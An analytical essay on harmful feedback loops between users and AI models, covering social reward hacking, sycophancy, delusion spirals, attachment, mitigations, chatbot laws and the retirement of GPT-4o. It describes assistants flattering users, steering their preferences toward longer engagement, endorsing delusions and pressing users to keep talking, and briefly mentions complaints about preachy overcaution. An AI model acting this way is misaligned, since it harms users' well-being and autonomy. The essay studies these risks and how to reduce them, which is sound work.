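The robot experiment also had a fixed standard of success, since a bottle's value did not change as the person worked with the robot. A long relationship with an assistant may change both what the user wants and how they judge its replies, so the standard of success may change too. Alignment research often treats a person's goals as stable and independent of the AI system. Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for the task of making a system serve a person's goals while the system and the person influence each other.

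Suppose someone wants to see friends more often in January, but by June, after months of nightly chats with an assistant, would rather talk to it. The assistant is doing well by the person's June preferences, which it helped to produce, but has failed by their January ones. Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, to the detriment of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it.

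Relationships between users and assistants raise three questions. Should the assistant satisfy a user's immediate wishes or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit? How can users make their own choices when the assistant keeps influencing their preferences? How should users balance the assistant's company against their need for other people?

Giving priority to the earlier preferences would be too simple, because people also change for good reasons. A student may come to love a subject they once only wanted to pass. Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users to recognise patterns that they would not endorse if they were aware of them. That seems a better standard, but the relationship has already changed the person deciding what to endorse. Kirk and colleagues offer no way to measure undue influence and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from legitimate change. The two invented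 cases that follow judge change by the person's original aim, which is workable over a month but might not be over ten years.

### A student and a tutor

Lena, 16, wants to pass an algebra exam that she will take without help. She works with an assistant every weekday for a month, and her homework marks rise from 70% to 95%. Her marks could rise like this whether she and the assistant adapted to each other in a healthy or a harmful way.

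| Test | Healthy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate strength | The tutor fits its hints to her work but still calls a wrong step wrong when she insists | It accepts the step because she insists |
| Repair | She says it has misunderstood where she is stuck, and the next hint addresses the right step | She stops correcting it and copies the answer |
| Freedom to disengage | The session ends when she says she has finished | It presses another exercise on her each time she tries to stop |
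| Self-regulation | Her score on a weekly test without the tutor rises from 50% to 70% | Her score stays at 50% |
| Calming direction | She is less anxious about starting a hard problem alone | She relaxes only when the tutor gives her the answer |

The weekly test is the most informative observation, provided its difficulty stays the same. We would learn little from how long Lena spends with the tutor, and her ratings could mislead us because a tutor that makes her try again before it explains may annoy her at the time but help her pass in June.

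### Nightly complaints about a colleague

Omar talks to an assistant every night about a colleague who, he says, takes credit for his work. He wants to stop dreading the office. During a typical conversation, his upset falls from 7 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and he rates the assistant highly. A measurement taken at the end of each chat would record a success.

The calming test instead measures how upset he is the next morning. In the healthy version, his average before work falls from 5 in the first week to 2 in the fourth. In the harmful version, it rises from 5 to 7, even though he still feels better each night. For self-regulation, it is useful to observe a night when he can't use the assistant. He might write down what happened and go to sleep, or lie awake composing the message he would have sent.

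Comparing how Omar and the assistant describe the colleague over the month tests for moderate strength. The assistant should respond to new events, but if its account of her motives becomes more negative along with Omar's when she has done nothing new, it is following his mood.

Repair matters most when the assistant suggests that she may not have known the work was Omar's, and he replies with annoyance that it doesn't understand. In the healthy version, the assistant asks what she knew and keeps the innocent explanation open until he gives a reason to reject it. In the harmful version, it apologises and agrees that she did it on purpose. Both exchanges end calmly, but in the second the assistant has dropped a point that might have helped him.

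The test of his freedom to disengage is how the assistant responds when he says he would rather talk about football. A healthy assistant talks about football, while a harmful one asks whether she was at the match, or brings her up the next evening because its memory profile lists her as his main concern.

Omar could be right about his colleague. If she is bullying him, his mornings may stay bad however good the conversations are, and a falling score could mean that he has learned to put up with the bullying. The test should also record whether he does anything outside the chat, such as keeping a record of his work, speaking to her or going to his manager, because a month of good conversations should make one of those easier.

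## What weakens a harmful loop?

A harmful loop weakens if the assistant stops exaggerating what the user believes, if the user stops following the assistant, or if the two lose the earlier text they have been building on. More evidence supports changing the assistant and its context than reminding or warning the user, but every measure has drawbacks. Withdrawing a model altogether, the most drastic measure, hurts the people most attached to it, and some of them rebuild the relationship elsewhere.

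In the simple model of overshooting replies, the user's conviction doubled in about 35 rounds when g, the exaggeration in each reply, was 1.2 and a, the fraction of the way the user moved toward the reply, was 0.1. Lowering either g to 1.1 or a to 0.05 would double this to about 70 rounds. Lowering g is easier in practice because a developer can do it for everyone with one update, while a depends on each user.

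### Keeping the assistant steady

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it. OpenAI planned to train the model to explain that lack of sleep is dangerous and to recommend rest.

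OpenAI reported that GPT-5's replies improved considerably after an update later that year. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the share of replies meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. OpenAI also described the model as over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. These scores rate the assistant's replies and don't measure whether any user became less dependent.

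OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training, announced in May 2026, that teaches ChatGPT to judge a request using what the user said earlier. A question about medicine doses means something different when the user described feeling hopeless forty messages earlier. In tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

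OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It can't mean a rise from 95%, because a rate that high can grow by only about 5%, so either the new tests were harder than the earlier ones or the company was measuring something different. The work also covers only self-harm and violence, and OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as the areas for possible expansion, so it is little help in judging whether ChatGPT still drifts into flattery or shared delusion.

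OpenAI can also switch a conversation to another model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that this might happen in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The new model may be better trained for such moments, but it still receives the earlier conversation as context. When reporters gave excerpts of Allan Brooks's transcript to Claude and Gemini, both continued much as ChatGPT had. Switching models without changing the context may therefore help less than expected.

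Instructions take less effort than training, and users can write their own. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who tried to reduce flattery by giving ChatGPT a persona or by phrasing requests as commands. The study records what people tried but didn't test whether it worked. Instructions can also overcorrect, as the instruction to put accuracy first did in *FIGS*. Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided, because some people rely on affirmation as support. This is a good reason for assistants to be kind, which they can do without endorsing false beliefs.

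### Clearing the context

Starting a new conversation should help because it removes the assistant's earlier claims from its context. Those claims did the most to sustain the delusion in the logs of delusional conversations. Suppose both sides have endorsed a delusion for ten rounds, and the user then writes only ordinary messages. Mehta and colleagues' estimates imply that the assistant has about a 2% chance of getting through its next eight replies without returning to the delusion if the same conversation continues, and about a 56% chance in a new one. This calculation assumes that the estimates reflect real influence and that the user doesn't carry the delusion into the new conversation.

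Some users carry a persona over from one chatbot to another. In 2025 chatbots in thousands of conversations began telling similar mystical stories about AI consciousness, which the researcher Adele Lopez named Spiralism. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), GPT-4o appeared to have started most of the cases that the organisation CivAI examined, but users had transferred the personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and other models. A fresh context can help someone who has begun to doubt, as Brooks had when he consulted Gemini, but a determined user can bring the same material into it.

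Limits on memory apply the same remedy between conversations. Jain and colleagues' tests suggest that these limits should reduce flattery, but Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that they may do little about attachment. They also remove useful personalisation. A tutoring assistant that forgets between sessions which algebra steps a student finds hard teaches less well, and the student has to explain the difficulty again each time.

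Memory can also weaken a harmful loop. The May 2026 update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. With the summaries, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

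That null result is encouraging because it suggests that the extra caution has little downside for most users. But it doesn't show how the notes affect someone they describe wrongly. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT more cautious with a user who doesn't know why.

### Testing whole conversations

To test for drift, a developer has to produce long conversations and grade them. Usually a second model plays the user, following a description such as "a lonely student who suspects a teacher of spying". The two models talk for a fixed number of turns, and a third model or a person scores the replies. The grader can look for the first bad reply or for scores that worsen during the conversation. *FIGS* found nearly all of its most severe failures after the first reply, which is the main argument for testing long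 conversations.

A headline safety score may not show whether the developer counted individual replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, only 36% of 20-reply conversations will contain no failure. A model that completes 95% of whole conversations without a failure is far safer.

The simulated user is a bigger problem, because it doesn't change as a person does. Suppose an assistant's replies always express 20% more conviction than the user has. If the user is scripted never to move, the grader will find the same mild exaggeration in the twentieth reply as in the first. A user who moves a tenth of the way toward each reply would be about 50% more convinced after 20 rounds, and one who moves halfway would be nearly seven times as convinced. The assistant is the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how far the tester chose to make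 the user move.

Better simulations would take that number from real people, for instance from studies that record a user's belief at several points in a conversation. Replaying real chat logs gives more natural messages, but the recorded user can't change either. Both kinds of test can still compare two versions of an assistant under the same pressure, but they can't predict how many users will end up in a spiral.

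### Interrupting and warning the user

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and several laws now require similar reminders, often every three hours. Very few of the people studied so far would have seen a reminder at that interval. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for no more than ten minutes at a time and still became somewhat attached. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest users averaged 28 minutes a day.

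Brooks, by contrast, spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT and could have received up to 100 break reminders over his 300 hours. A break might at least have let him sleep. But a reminder doesn't change the context or the assistant, so the user returns to the same conversation.

Notices that the user is talking to a machine are even less promising as a remedy for sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence. People attached to an assistant often already know what it is. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had relied on one companion for over a year, knew it wasn't human, and grieved when an update made it seem distant.

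A warning that the assistant tends to agree with users would be more informative. Warnings lowered the risk in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that people also need ways to check the answers. Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study had invented several. They compared the reply with other models' answers, books or a web search, asked the question while posing as someone else, or proposed an obviously bad idea to see whether ChatGPT would praise it.

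Contact with other people can also weaken a loop. ChatGPT directs users in crisis to hotlines, and in August 2025 OpenAI was exploring ways to let them contact friends or relatives with one click. After the GPT-5 update, ChatGPT also stated more clearly that it can't replace human relationships. One referral is unlikely to be enough for a user who is already convinced. In the Chandra model, such a user begins to doubt only after outside facts outnumber the reports of an assistant that always flatters.

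Companies may also have mixed motives about sending users away. The Decoder notes that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that holding people's attention was not its goal.

### What the laws require

American laws on companion chatbots mostly require notices and crisis referrals for adults, and reserve limits on time, memory and flattery for minors. China's rules go further for adults.

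| Law | In effect | Reminders during long use | Other relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | All users, every three hours: this is not a human | Crisis referrals |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Known minors, every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | Crisis referrals |
| China | July 2026 | All users, after two hours: take a break | No design that induces emotional dependence |
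| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Adults every three hours, minors every hour: this is not a human | Measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Minors, every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | No simulated distress when a minor wants to leave |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Minors, at unspecified intervals | Default limits on time and memory, and measures against excessive flattery |

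New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and again at least every three hours. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the text of California's first law on the subject, adds advice to take a break, but only for users the company knows are minors.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the California text doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear how long a pause must last before the interaction counts as a new one. Gluck also thinks the definitions in California and Washington may cover general assistants, because they depend on what a system can do rather than how a company sells it.

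According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), Oregon's rule bars a chatbot from generating a message that simulates emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation. Another firm, Hunton, says Washington's law requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship or prolong it.

California's second law comes closest to regulating the loop itself. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a minor's sessions stop after one hour by default, with a limit of two hours a day across one company's chatbots, and only a parent can change these settings. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, though a company may turn it on for users of 16 and 17 if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving minors disproportionate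 praise, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient.

The rules on romance and sentience have some support in chat logs. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. This difference was smaller than the one after romantic messages, and its cause is just as uncertain. However, apart from claims about the chatbot's own nature, the law's list of 14 behaviours doesn't mention confirming a false belief, so an assistant could politely agree with a delusion without offering excessive praise.

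SB 1119 may also leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones. It deletes the earlier law's three-hour break reminder for known minors but sets no start date for that deletion. California bills usually take effect on the next 1 January, while the new limits begin on 1 July 2027. Unless another provision covers the interval, California would require no break reminders for six months.

The law has broad backing. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it.

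A wider rule can have drawbacks, as China's experience shows. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes a ban on "excessively catering to users" of any age in ways that induce dependence. The rules cover services built around sustained emotional interaction, but largely leave companies to decide which services qualify. The country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded by shutting down users' custom personas with about ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Smaller apps kept running, so users who wanted a companion could switch to those.

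### The retirement of GPT-4o

Protests over the removal of GPT-4o made OpenAI restore it in August 2025, but the company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at roughly 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

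The protests were about both companionship and work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grief into collective protest, and that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the change itself.

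These figures can't show how many users suffered, since the posts came from just 381 accounts and all carried a hashtag in support of keeping the model. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, has the same limitation. But it does show that, besides objecting to the loss of a companion, users doubted that the replacements were adequate and questioned how OpenAI managed changes to its models.

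Many of the protesters described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that the models' empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to something else, such as the safeguards that Quiroz-Gutierrez says OpenAI added to discourage social relationships with the chatbot. OpenAI promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses", and it now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Letting users choose is a sensible response to the charge of paternalism, but it gives them back some control over the loop, and they often prefer a flattering assistant. Making an assistant warmer also tends to make it agree more.

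It is harder to tell whether the retirement helped. Posts about Spiralism fell sharply afterwards, as one would expect if GPT-4o had been sustaining it. But interest may have been fading anyway, and TechRepublic reports that about half the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active on the subject. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the version used in ChatGPT from that interface, leaving an older one from November 2024.

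Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed a psychologist who expected most healthy users to cope but thought a few might grieve as they would for a friend. Longer notice would give those people time to find other support, but it would also prolong a harmful loop.

### Fiction, prayer and false alarms

Any measure that depends on spotting a harmful conversation will interrupt many harmless ones. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations, about 76 in every 100,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Suppose a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 100,000 conversations, it will find 61 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so 94% of its warnings will be mistaken.

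A delusion detector would make more mistakes with some users than with others. Messages from a novelist writing in the voice of a prophet, or from a believer who mentions that God answered a prayer that morning, look much more like delusions than a request for a recipe does. Even the human raters of the delusion logs often disagreed about such messages. A detector that required stronger evidence would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in trouble.

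The best response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking "Is this for a story?" takes the novelist a few seconds to answer and makes the next decision more accurate. Switching models mid-conversation may spoil an evening's work. A message to a relative could expose someone's private beliefs, so it needs much stronger evidence than a single flag.
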